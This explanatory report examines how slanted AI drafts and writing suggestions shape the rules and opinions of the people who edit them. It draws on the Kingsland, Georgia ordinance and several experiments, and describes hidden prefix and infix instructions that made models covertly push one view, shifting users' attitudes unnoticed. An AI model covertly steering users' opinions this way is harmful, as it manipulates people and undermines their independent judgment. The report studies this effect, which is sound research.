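# Anchoring and latent persuasion when humans edit AI-drafted rule proposals

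## What a slanted first draft is and how to measure what review removes

Public officials have begun to use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to write first drafts of rule proposals. A rule proposal is a text that someone puts forward for adoption, such as an ordinance, a regulation or a principle for an AI system's behaviour. A person usually edits the draft, and a council or other body may then vote on it. Anchoring and latent persuasion are two ways the draft can influence the outcome. In anchoring, the final text stays close to the draft because the editor started from it. In latent persuasion, the editor's own opinion moves towards the view expressed in the draft while they work on it. Both affect whether human review corrects the slant of a machine-written draft or passes it on.

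Kingsland, a small city in the US state of Georgia, is an unusually well-documented case. In December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, had heard talk of a data center coming to the city, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed by DeKalb County, also in Georgia, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the city council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised the work before the vote without knowing who had done it. These details come from Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), for which the journalist Steven Hsieh obtained 1,974 of Spell's chat sessions through a public records request. The sessions show that ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the document.

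Spell says every ordinance gets human review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. The ordinance required large data centers to be at least 500 feet from residential property lines and let the city reduce that distance to 300 feet across a highway. Even if people did review it, an outsider cannot tell from the adopted text alone whether they judged those distances right or simply left them unchanged.

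### Where slant sits in a draft

Slant is a draft's lean towards one side of a disputed question. It differs from error. The Kingsland ordinance named a Heavy Industrial district that the city's code reportedly does not contain, which a reviewer could have caught by checking the code. No document settles how far a data center should stand from a house or who should grant exceptions. The ordinance let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that Tom's Hardware says Kingsland typically gives to its planning commission or council. Giving a manager that discretion is a political choice, and there are arguments for it.

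A draft can be slanted by what it asserts. "Data centers shall stand at least 300 feet from any home" settles a disputed distance, and anyone who reads the line can see the number. ChatGPT added such assertions to a 2023 ordinance for Porto Alegre, Brazil. A councilman had asked for a law to stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters. Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* reports that the model also proposed a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and an exemption from water bills if the city missed it.

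Framing can slant a rule without changing what it requires or allows. "To protect residents from noise, the city shall confine data centers to industrial districts" and "To attract investment, the city shall open its industrial districts to data centers" could allow building on the same land. The difference may matter when a council member considers whether the draft protects residents enough, or later, when an official interprets an unclear clause in light of the rule's stated purpose.

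A draft can also be slanted by omission. "Generator noise shall not exceed 65 decibels at the property line" looks like a complete rule, but the ordinance containing it may never mention water use. The editor has no sentence to strike out and has to get the missing subject from outside the draft, so line-by-line editing probably works least well against this kind of slant.

A draft can be slanted without anyone intending it. An opinionated model is a language model that produces one view more often than others, which may be because someone instructed it to or by accident of training. The slant may also come from the material a person supplies. For instance, Kingsland's noise limits and its rule on cooling systems came from the DeKalb draft that Spell gave to ChatGPT.

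### Why anchoring and latent persuasion are different problems

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring as making "estimates, which are biased toward the initially presented values" (quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024). In a typical experiment, a person sees a number, judges whether the true quantity is higher or lower, and then gives an estimate, which tends to be too close to that number. When someone edits an AI-drafted rule proposal, the anchor is the draft itself. The editor may reword much of it and still leave the distances, the order of topics and the division of powers roughly as the model wrote them.

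*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer term, latent persuasion, for a shift in opinion that a writing assistant causes by making some views easier to express than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it may happen without anyone composing a message to convince an audience. The idea extends research on defaults, which shows that people often take the most convenient option. People can see a default option on a form, but a model's users and even its developers may be unable to see that it favors one opinion. In the paper's online experiment, the model's slant showed up both in what participants wrote and in their answers to a later survey.

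In practice, anchoring and latent persuasion differ in whether the editor's own standard of judgment changes. Suppose an editor believes a buffer of 600 feet is right and receives a draft proposing 300. She raises the figure to 450 and stops. If a colleague asks her the next day what the buffer should be, she still answers 600. The draft has anchored the text, but her own view is unchanged, and she can still apply it on a second reading or in the debate before the vote.

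Now suppose she makes the same edit, leaving the same text, but while working through the draft she has come to think 450 feet is about right. This time she will find nothing to change on a second reading, because the draft has shifted both the text and the standard she checks it against. More review by the same person therefore adds little. She may also carry her new opinion into the council's debate or the next rule she writes.

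Researchers can tell these cases apart only by comparing the final texts, to see how the draft affected the rule, and questioning the writers afterwards, to see how it affected their views. The attitude shift is the difference between the opinions reported after the task by people who had a slanted assistant and by people who did not. Either effect can occur without the other. A tired editor may leave a draft unchanged without believing it, while a diligent one may restore her 600 feet but become less sure of the figure.

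Anchoring and latent persuasion are harder to separate in theory. In the older account of anchoring, people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In a later account, the anchor brings to mind considerations that fit it. Anchoring would then partly change what a person is thinking about, which makes it similar to latent persuasion. The two measurements remain distinct whichever account is right.

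### The share of slant retained

To measure what review removes, a researcher can write two drafts of the same rule that lean in opposite directions, assign editors to one or the other at random, and compare the results. The share of slant retained is

$$
\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{mean final text from draft A} - \text{mean final text from draft B}}{\text{draft A} - \text{draft B}}
$$

Suppose a rule on buffers can be reduced to one number. Draft A proposes 300 feet and draft B proposes 700. After editing, the rules that began as draft A average 420 feet and those that began as draft B average 580. The gap narrowed from 400 feet to 160, so the share retained is 160/400, or 0.4, and review removed the other 60 percent.

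A share of 0 means that the two groups' final rules had the same average, so review fully corrected the difference between the drafts. A share of 1 means that the whole difference survived. Saying that review "corrects" or "inherits" a slant describes these two extremes, and most results will probably fall between them. The share can also fall outside this range. If editors dislike being steered and overcompensate, so that the 300-foot draft leads to rules averaging 540 feet and the 700-foot draft to rules averaging 460, the share is −0.2.

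The formula has the same form as the anchoring index for numerical guesses that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor. Other participants then saw an anchor at the 15th or the 85th percentile of those estimates, judged whether the truth was higher or lower, and gave their own estimate. The index divides the gap between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups by the gap between the anchors. The share of slant retained uses means, which co-writing experiments commonly report, although medians are less sensitive to a few extreme answers.

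In a well-known example retold in Shortform's *The Anchoring Effect*, people estimated the height of the tallest redwood. Those who first considered 1,200 feet guessed 844 on average, and those who first considered 180 feet guessed 282, which gives an index of 0.55. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6, and *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a human study with 0.61. These figures give a sense of scale but are poor forecasts for rule drafting, because an official editing an ordinance may know the subject well and have weeks to think about it, while someone guessing a redwood's height has little information besides the anchor.

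A logarithmic version may be better for quantities that people compare by ratio. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses one in tests on language models, replacing each estimate and anchor with its logarithm. Applied to the buffer example, this version gives 0.38 instead of 0.40.

Comparing two drafts doesn't show how far each one moved its editors from what they would have written unaided. Suppose a third group of editors writes the rule without a draft and averages 560 feet. Draft A then pulled its editors 140 feet below the unaided figure, out of a possible 260, a share of 0.54. Draft B pulled its editors up by 20 feet out of a possible 140, a share of 0.14. The overall 0.4 is a weighted average of the two, so it hides how much more strongly the draft with the shorter buffer influenced its editors. The unaided group also helps detect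 a worse problem, an omission that both drafts share. If neither draft mentions water use, and none of the final rules do either, the share retained on the buffer could be 0 even though every editor has inherited the same omission.

Few rules reduce to one number, so a researcher often has to score the text first. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label each sentence by the side it supported, counted one side as 1, the other as −1 and anything else as 0, and took the average. The formula can then be applied to prose, but the average gives a decisive clause the same weight as a polite remark in the preamble, and it misses omitted topics because judges have no sentence to label.

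### Influence without being misled

A high share retained does not show that any particular reviewer made a mistake. A reviewer who agrees with a draft after thinking it over may have held that view all along, or the draft may have given her a good reason she had not considered. A draft from a well-informed source is also evidence, so it makes sense to move some way towards it. The 2026 study of language models separates these cases for the models it tests by presenting the same number as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable reference source. Moving towards the number is hard to defend in the first case but may be quite reasonable in the second.

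So a final text that resembles its draft is weak evidence that the draft influenced the editor. *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, describes another Kingsland ordinance, which required small homes to stand at least 152 metres (about 500 feet) from existing single-family subdivisions. Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. Even if he had remembered, that would not have settled whether the draft influenced him, since he might have chosen the same figure without it. Only a comparison with editors who had a different draft, or none, can show influence. When that comparison yields a large share retained, similar people have adopted different rules on the same question because they were given different drafts. That is troubling even if each of them could defend the result, and more so if the draft's lean came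 from an accident of training and carried no information about the city's needs.

### Inline suggestions and complete drafts

The experiments and the practice of rule drafting mostly involve different kinds of assistance. An inline suggestion is a continuation that appears at the cursor while a person writes, who can accept it, change it or ignore it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could take it word by word with the tab key. A complete draft is a whole text that the model writes before the human editor begins. Most co-writing experiments have tested inline suggestions, while officials who use AI for rules mostly start from complete drafts, as Spell did. New Zealand's parliamentary drafting office has likewise tested AI first drafts of the explanatory notes that accompany its bills, according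 to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

An editor who ignores the slant in a complete draft passes all of it on, whereas a writer who ignores every inline suggestion is left with her own text or an empty page. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, reported for the Associated Press that a councilman in Porto Alegre put ChatGPT's text before his colleagues without a single change. A complete draft also fixes the list of topics in advance, which leaves more room for slant through omission than when a person decides what each paragraph will be about.

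Complete drafts may well slant the final text more than inline suggestions do, but inline suggestions could have more effect on the editor's opinions. An editor can read a complete draft as someone else's work and argue with it, whereas an inline suggestion appears in the middle of her own sentence, and once she accepts it, the words stand under her name. Results from one form therefore may not apply to the other. The share retained is also a poor fit for inline suggestions because there is no complete starting text to use as the denominator, so Jakesch and colleagues report how far each assisted group differed from a control group that wrote alone.

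## How opinionated suggestions change what people write

Researchers already knew that predictive text with a positive or negative lean could sway restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch and colleagues then tested its effect on writing about a public issue. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to join a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and to write at least five sentences. They chose this question because it is political and easy to understand, but not so controversial that entrenched views would hinder discussion.

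The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group of 507 people wrote without an assistant, 508 had an assistant that argued social media is good for society, and 491 had one that argued it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts.

### How the researchers slanted the assistant

The assistant ran on a 2022 version of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, which Jakesch and colleagues did not retrain. Each time a participant paused, the software sent the model the text so far, along with instructions that the participant never saw.

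One instruction, a prefix, came before the participant's text and asked the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials the prefix worked until a participant argued firmly for the other side. The model then continued the participant's argument, as expected of a system that predicts likely continuations. So the researchers added an infix, an instruction inserted just before the participant's latest sentence, which read "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good/bad". With the infix, someone who had written three critical sentences could still receive a favorable suggestion for the fourth.

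The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected texts, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce text expressing the intended opinion. Two short hidden instructions worked better. Anyone who runs a writing assistant could add similar instructions, and users would have no direct way to see them.

### What reached the posts

The judges labeled 9,223 sentences by whether each argued that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labeled a sentence, they agreed 84 percent of the time. The control group leaned slightly against social media, with 38 percent of its sentences critical and 28 percent favorable.

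Participants with the supportive assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are best read as odds ratios. On that reading, the supportive assistant raised the favorable share of sentences from 28 to about 44 percent, and the critical assistant raised the critical share from 38 to about 55 percent. On the scale from −1 to 1, each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

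On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any words from the model. Another 25 percent were written jointly, usually with the participant starting the sentence and the model finishing it, and 11.5 percent came entirely from the model. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of their post. Participants accepted more suggestions when the model probably shared their view.

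Participants received $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they had a reason to accept whatever was suggested and finish early. Convenience explains part of the effect. Among people who spent less than 160 seconds on their posts, the difference from the control group was 0.38. Among those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, it was still 0.20 (d = 0.34). But participants chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have cared more about the question, so this doesn't show that more time would have halved the effect on the hurried writers.

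The slant was present from the first sentence and did not grow as people wrote. Control participants tended to open with favorable points and end with critical ones. Posts written with the critical assistant also started more positively than they ended, but they were more negative throughout. Participants seem to have kept their usual argument structure while the assistant changed the balance of points within it. The software recorded every keystroke, which later allowed a reanalysis of how views shift during writing.

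### A rough share of slant retained

The following rough estimate of the share of the suggestions' slant that stayed in people's writing uses figures from Jakesch and colleagues, who did not calculate it themselves. It assumes that their inline suggestions can stand in for a complete draft.

The two assisted groups moved away from the control group in opposite directions by about 0.29 each, so their posts were about 0.58 apart. To see how slanted the suggestions were, the researchers had judges label a sample of them. Among whole-sentence suggestions, 86 percent supported the intended side and 8 percent were balanced. That leaves 6 percent. If all of these argued for the other side, the average suggestion scored 0.80 towards the intended side, and if none did, it scored 0.86. The suggestions of the two assistants were therefore between 1.60 and 1.72 apart:

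$$
\text{share retained} \approx \frac{0.58}{1.60 \text{ to } 1.72} \approx 0.34 \text{ to } 0.36
$$

So roughly a third of the slant in the suggestions reached the posts.

That may be too low. When the model completed sentences that participants had begun, only 62 percent of its completions supported the intended side, and 19 percent argued both sides. Treating the rest in the same way puts the two assistants only 0.86 to 1.24 apart, which gives a share between 0.47 and 0.67. Participants saw both kinds of suggestion, so a figure covering both would lie between a third and two thirds. However, the completions were probably less slanted because the model was continuing the participants' own words, so the whole-sentence figure is a cleaner measure of the assistant's slant.

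The same numbers are weak evidence that the slant spread beyond the words people accepted. Suppose the sentences taken entirely from the model were as slanted as the average whole-sentence suggestion, the joint sentences were as slanted as the average completion, and everything else was neutral. The two groups' posts would then have been 0.40 to 0.51 apart, but the actual gap was 0.58. People may have picked up the model's arguments from suggestions they ignored and put them in their own words. Or they may simply have accepted the most one-sided suggestions, which would also explain the larger gap.

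### What participants believed and noticed afterwards

After writing, participants answered a survey that asked whether social media is good for society overall. In the control group, 35 percent said it is, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the supportive assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by d = 0.19. Both shifts were less than half the size of the effect on the posts, as one would expect if some participants accepted sentences they did not fully believe.

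Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose opinion matched the model's, only 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Participants who held the opposite view noticed the imbalance more often, but only 30 percent did, and more than half called the suggestions balanced. Only 15 percent of this group said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, about 34 percent of those who agreed with the model said yes, compared with about 20 percent of those who disagreed.

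A common worry about such experiments is that participants guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. In these answers, about 14 percent of participants mentioned that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it was about what people think of social media or how they use writing assistants.

The comparison between people who agreed and disagreed with the model has a weakness, though. The researchers asked participants only after the task what they had believed before it, to avoid making them commit to a position before writing. Even these recollections differed by 14 percent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. Some people counted as agreeing with the model from the start may therefore have been persuaded by it.

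The slant was also much stronger than most users are likely to encounter. Jakesch and colleagues chose it to test what such a model could do, and they expect most deployed models to have less definite opinions. But their participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while an official may use the same model every week. The experiment covered one topic and used a model that is now several generations old. Later experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found that writing and attitudes moved towards the model's position on other issues too.

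### Slant that nobody asked for

Officials who ask a chatbot to draft an ordinance usually don't tell it which side to take, so it matters whether a slant the model acquired in training also passes into people's writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, a favorite public figure, and a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. In each country, participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

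The instructions to the model did not mention culture. In a trial run, the researchers had added a line asking for American suggestions, but GPT-4o produced Western suggestions with or without that line. It adapted to an Indian context only after the writer had supplied one.

Participants mostly rejected slanted suggestions when the slant was easy to see. The first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. With one exception, the first public figures it suggested were Western, and no Indian participant wrote about the first name offered. Three essays by Indian participants with suggestions named sushi, which no Indian participant without suggestions chose. About the same share wrote about Christmas with suggestions (13.9 percent) as without (12.5 percent), and 44 percent chose an Indian public figure with suggestions,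 compared with 54 percent without. Only 36 Indian writers had suggestions and 24 did not, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The way people wrote changed more clearly. Agarwal and colleagues converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when both groups did (d = 0.44). Some of this difference may arise whenever people share an assistant, since essays also became more alike within each country. But suggestions moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones (d = 0.22) more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). These results are less certain than they look because the statistical tests treat each pair of essays as separate evidence, although every essay appears in many pairs.

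The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay whether its author was Indian or American. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent for unaided essays and 83.5 percent for essays written with suggestions. For the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, close to the 55 percent achievable by always guessing "Indian". People had little reason to mention national dishes or festivals in a leave request, so the suggestions had probably changed their phrasing and tone.

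Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described its religious meaning and how they worshipped. Those who wrote with suggestions tended to give an accurate but more generic account of sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An editor of a rule proposal might similarly correct a wrong number in a clause but leave a bland statement of purpose that omits what the town cares about most.

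Indian participants also relied more on the assistant. About 53 percent of the characters in their essays came from suggestions, compared with 42 percent for the Americans, and this may explain part of the difference between the countries. No group had an assistant that leaned towards Indian culture, so the share of slant retained can't be calculated here.

An experiment listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository suggested that a model's preferences may also influence which topics people choose. In it, 200 people introduced themselves to others with help from a model trained to favor one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. This influence could slant a text by leading people to leave other topics out.

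### Suggestions that run against a stereotype

People often start writing with their own assumptions, and a suggestion may have to compete with these. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories on their phones from supplied opening lines, such as one about a visit to the doctor. While writing, 340 of them saw up to three suggested next words at a time, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and the other 74 saw none. For each story, hidden instructions told the model making the suggestions either to follow a gender stereotype, such as by making the doctor a man, or to go against it.

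The table gives the percentage of characters who went against the stereotype, among stories that made the character's gender clear. These were women in the detective, president and doctor stories, and same-sex partners in the wedding stories, which began with a character called Sherry or Joe. The percentages are calculated from ratios that Baumler and Daumé report. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies the formula for the share of slant retained and assumes that the model always suggested the intended gender.

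| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that follow the stereotype | Suggestions that go against it | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% | 0.33 |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% | 0.33 |
| Sherry's partner | 15% | 11% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Joe's partner | 8% | 8% | 25% | 0.17 |

Suggestions that went against the stereotype made a large difference in most of the stories. But even when every suggestion did so, most characters still fit the stereotype in every row. Baumler and Daumé conclude that removing bias from a model's suggestions may not be enough to remove it from what people write with them. They give the example of US detectives, 26.3 percent of whom were women in 2023. They estimate that if a model suggested female detectives at that rate, only 17.7 percent of detectives in the resulting stories would be women. For the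 stories to reach 26.3 percent, the model would have to suggest women 52.2 percent of the time.

They also found that suggestions in line with the stereotype had no significant effect compared with writing alone. This doesn't show that such suggestions are harmless, because unaided writers already made 87 percent of their detectives men, which left the model little room to push them further. It cut the proportion of women from 13 to 9 percent, about a third of the distance to zero, while suggestions of women covered about a third of the distance to 100 percent. Relative to the starting point, the effect was about equally strong in both directions for the detective, but less even for the doctor and the president.

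### Career plans written with a chatbot

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that students could question while they wrote, which is closer to how officials use AI for drafting. They gave 123 students a short biography of a fictional graduate and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. The biographies came in pairs that were identical except for name and pronouns. One group worked without AI. A second had a chatbot instructed to go by the person's skills and experience, and a third had one with hidden instructions to favor stereotypically male careers for men and stereotypically female careers for women.

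Hossain and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in each plan were "agentic", meaning that they described the person as independent, driven or successful. The gap between plans for men and plans for women was 0.117 without AI, 0.032 with the neutral chatbot and 0.242 with the biased one. When the models wrote plans entirely by themselves, the gap was 0.019 for the neutral version and 0.343 for the biased version. Applying the formula to these figures gives

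$$
\frac{0.242 - 0.032}{0.343 - 0.019} \approx 0.65
$$

The choice of occupation, on which the rest of a career plan depends, retained even more of the slant than the tone did. With the biased chatbot, 71.4 percent of the students' plans recommended a job dominated by the person's own gender, compared with 39 percent with the neutral chatbot. The figures for the models alone were 74 and 35.1 percent, so the share retained is about 0.83. Both shares are calculated from the published figures, and they are imprecise because each combination of chatbot and gender had only about 20 students.

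Almost all of the effect was in plans about women, where the biased chatbot lowered the agentic share from 0.632 to 0.481. The change in plans about men was small and not statistically significant. None of the 42 students who used the biased chatbot reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. On average, they rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower than students with the neutral chatbot did.

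Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may even reduce stereotyping, since the neutral chatbot led to the smallest gap. That is possible, but the difference from writing without AI was not significant for occupations or for the language used about women. The neutral chatbot may also have steered students toward male-dominated jobs for everyone, which would not create a gap between the plans for women and men. Students who used it recommended such jobs for about 60 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men.

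### Why the results differ

*Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), an experiment by Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues, found no transfer of gender bias to the peer reviews that German-speaking students wrote with AI support. The researchers looked for bias in the model's internal representations, its suggestions and the students' reviews. They concluded that this kind of support can be used in some educational settings without introducing bias.

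Hossain and colleagues' explanation is that the assistant's suggestions had no measurable gender bias, so the students had none to pick up. The formula's denominator was close to zero, which leaves the share retained undefined. The German result therefore does not show that the students corrected a slant.

It does show that a biased model need not produce biased suggestions. *Bias at a Second Glance* (2022), an earlier analysis of 9,165 German peer reviews, found substantial gender and racial bias in common German language models, but warned that bias in a base model does not necessarily carry over after fine-tuning for a particular task. A city that wants to know whether its drafting tool is slanted would learn more from testing the drafts it produces for real requests than from published tests of the underlying model.

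Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what people would have written without the assistant. The social media posts and the detective stories both retained about a third of the slant, yet the assistant seems powerful in the first experiment and weak in the second. Opinion about social media was fairly evenly divided, so a shift of that size was enough to decide which view most posts took. Unaided writers made the detective a man almost seven times out of eight, so a similar shift still left men in the majority. By the same logic, a slanted draft is most likely to decide the outcome when its reviewers are undecided or divided.

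Existing beliefs also affect which suggestions people accept. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants who probably agreed with the model accepted more of its suggestions. Similarly, Baumler and Daumé found that participants who thought women were seen as more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the model suggested them. An editor's beliefs therefore offer some protection against a draft that contradicts them, but very little against one that exaggerates them.

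People may also keep more of the slant when the AI supplies more text. The share retained was between 0.17 and 0.33 for single words, at least a third for suggested sentences, and 0.65 or more for a chatbot that could supply whole passages. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. If that pattern holds, complete drafts should pass on even more slant. But the three experiments used different tasks, models and measures, and none varied the amount of text supplied while holding the slant constant.

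## How writing with a slanted assistant changes what people later say they believe

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that people's survey answers moved towards the view their writing assistant favored. But their experiment covered a single topic and did not record what participants believed before they wrote. Four of the five researchers and two others then ran a larger test, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before they collected any data.

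### A slanted assistant and a list of its arguments

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about using standardized tests in education. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes three groups. One wrote alone. Another received inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to favor standardized testing. The third had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before starting. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

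Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who had written with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone.

Reading the arguments in a list had a weaker effect on people's views than writing with the assistant. Someone who has never thought much about testing may learn something from the argument in a suggestion, but if learning were the only cause, the list should have had as large an effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the model's view into their own text.

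Repetition and timing could explain some of the difference, though. Participants saw the list once, before they began writing, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly as they wrote, each continuing the sentence they had just typed.

The group with the list was the closest of the three to an editor who receives a complete draft, since both read the model's arguments before writing anything. This is a reason to expect complete drafts to change opinions less than inline suggestions do. But an editor also spends time reworking the model's sentences, which nobody in that group had to do.

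About 30 percent of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports the same for all the topics in the study. Because these people chose to refuse every suggestion, they may have differed from the control group from the start. That difference probably makes the finding stronger. In the 2023 experiment, participants accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model, so people who refused all of them probably began further from its position than average. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that mere exposure to the suggestions "may be enough".

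If she is right, an editor could delete every slanted sentence and still argue for the model's position at the council meeting.

### Opinions measured weeks earlier, and two kinds of warning

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote, so, unlike in 2023, the researchers did not have to rely on participants' recollections.

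Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. Science News gives an example from the death penalty essays. When a participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

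People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a single survey because it rules out the possibility that the assisted group already leaned that way.

The researchers also told some participants that the assistant was biased before they started writing, and told others immediately after they finished. They expected the early warning to help, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. Neither message reduced the shift.

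Warnings may still have some effect. The researchers split 1,097 people across several groups and four issues, so they could have missed a modest reduction. The warning's wording may also matter. Science News likens it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, which mainly prompts people to check facts. The sentence about the death penalty contains little that a fact-checker could mark as false, because it argues one side of a legal dispute.

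Participants were also poor judges of how the assistant had affected them. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most said the assistant had not influenced their thinking. So a city manager who says a chatbot only helped with the wording may be sincere, but his statement is weak evidence of whether it changed his views.

### What half a point means for a divided group

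The press accounts describe a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal, with 20 at each point, so that 40 are on the no side, 40 are on the yes side and 20 are unsure. If 45 people, drawn evenly from the four lower points, each move up one point, the average rises by 0.45. The yes side then grows to about 51 people and the no side shrinks to about 29.

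That is a large change, but a much smaller one can produce the same average. If the 20 firm opponents became mild opponents and the 20 mild supporters became firm ones, the average would rise by 0.40 and the split would still be 40 to 40. To know whether a shift could change a decision, we need to know how many people crossed the midpoint, which an average does not show.

The example also assumes that all 100 people used the same slanted assistant. If only ten had, the yes side would gain about one person. Naaman is describing widespread use when he tells Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. Use in a small city is usually more limited, with one official drafting a rule and everyone else reading it. But one changed mind can still decide a vote in a council of three or five, and the others often go to the official who drafted the rule with questions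 about it.

### Discussing a policy with a chatbot

Besides writing with AI, officials ask it to explain policies and assess their plans. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of use with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one liberal and another conservative, and the third was neutral.

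In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure policies, asked the chatbot about them, and gave their opinion again on a seven-point scale. One was the kind of policy conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve, and the other was the kind liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. About 81 percent of first messages just asked what the policy was.

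Among Democrats discussing a conservative policy, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger move to the right by about 2.7, compared with the neutral one. The liberal chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger move to the left by about 2.3. On liberal policies, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger move to the right by about four in both parties. (These ratios are calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper.)

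The biased chatbots did not always make a difference. Republicans who heard a conservative case for a conservative policy moved no further than those with the neutral chatbot, probably because they already supported it. On liberal policies, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties to the left. Nobody did the task without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether the neutral chatbot was also slanted or people just liked the policies more once they understood them.

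In the second task, which was closer to governing, participants played a city mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, asked the chatbot to comment on it, discussed it for at least three messages and then made a final allocation. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each area's share of the budget for people whose chatbot opposed their politics, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

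| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Democrats moved 8.4 percent of the budget out of education and welfare relative to their own first allocations, and Republicans moved the same share into them. When Fisher and colleagues compared the biased chatbots with the neutral one, 12 of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

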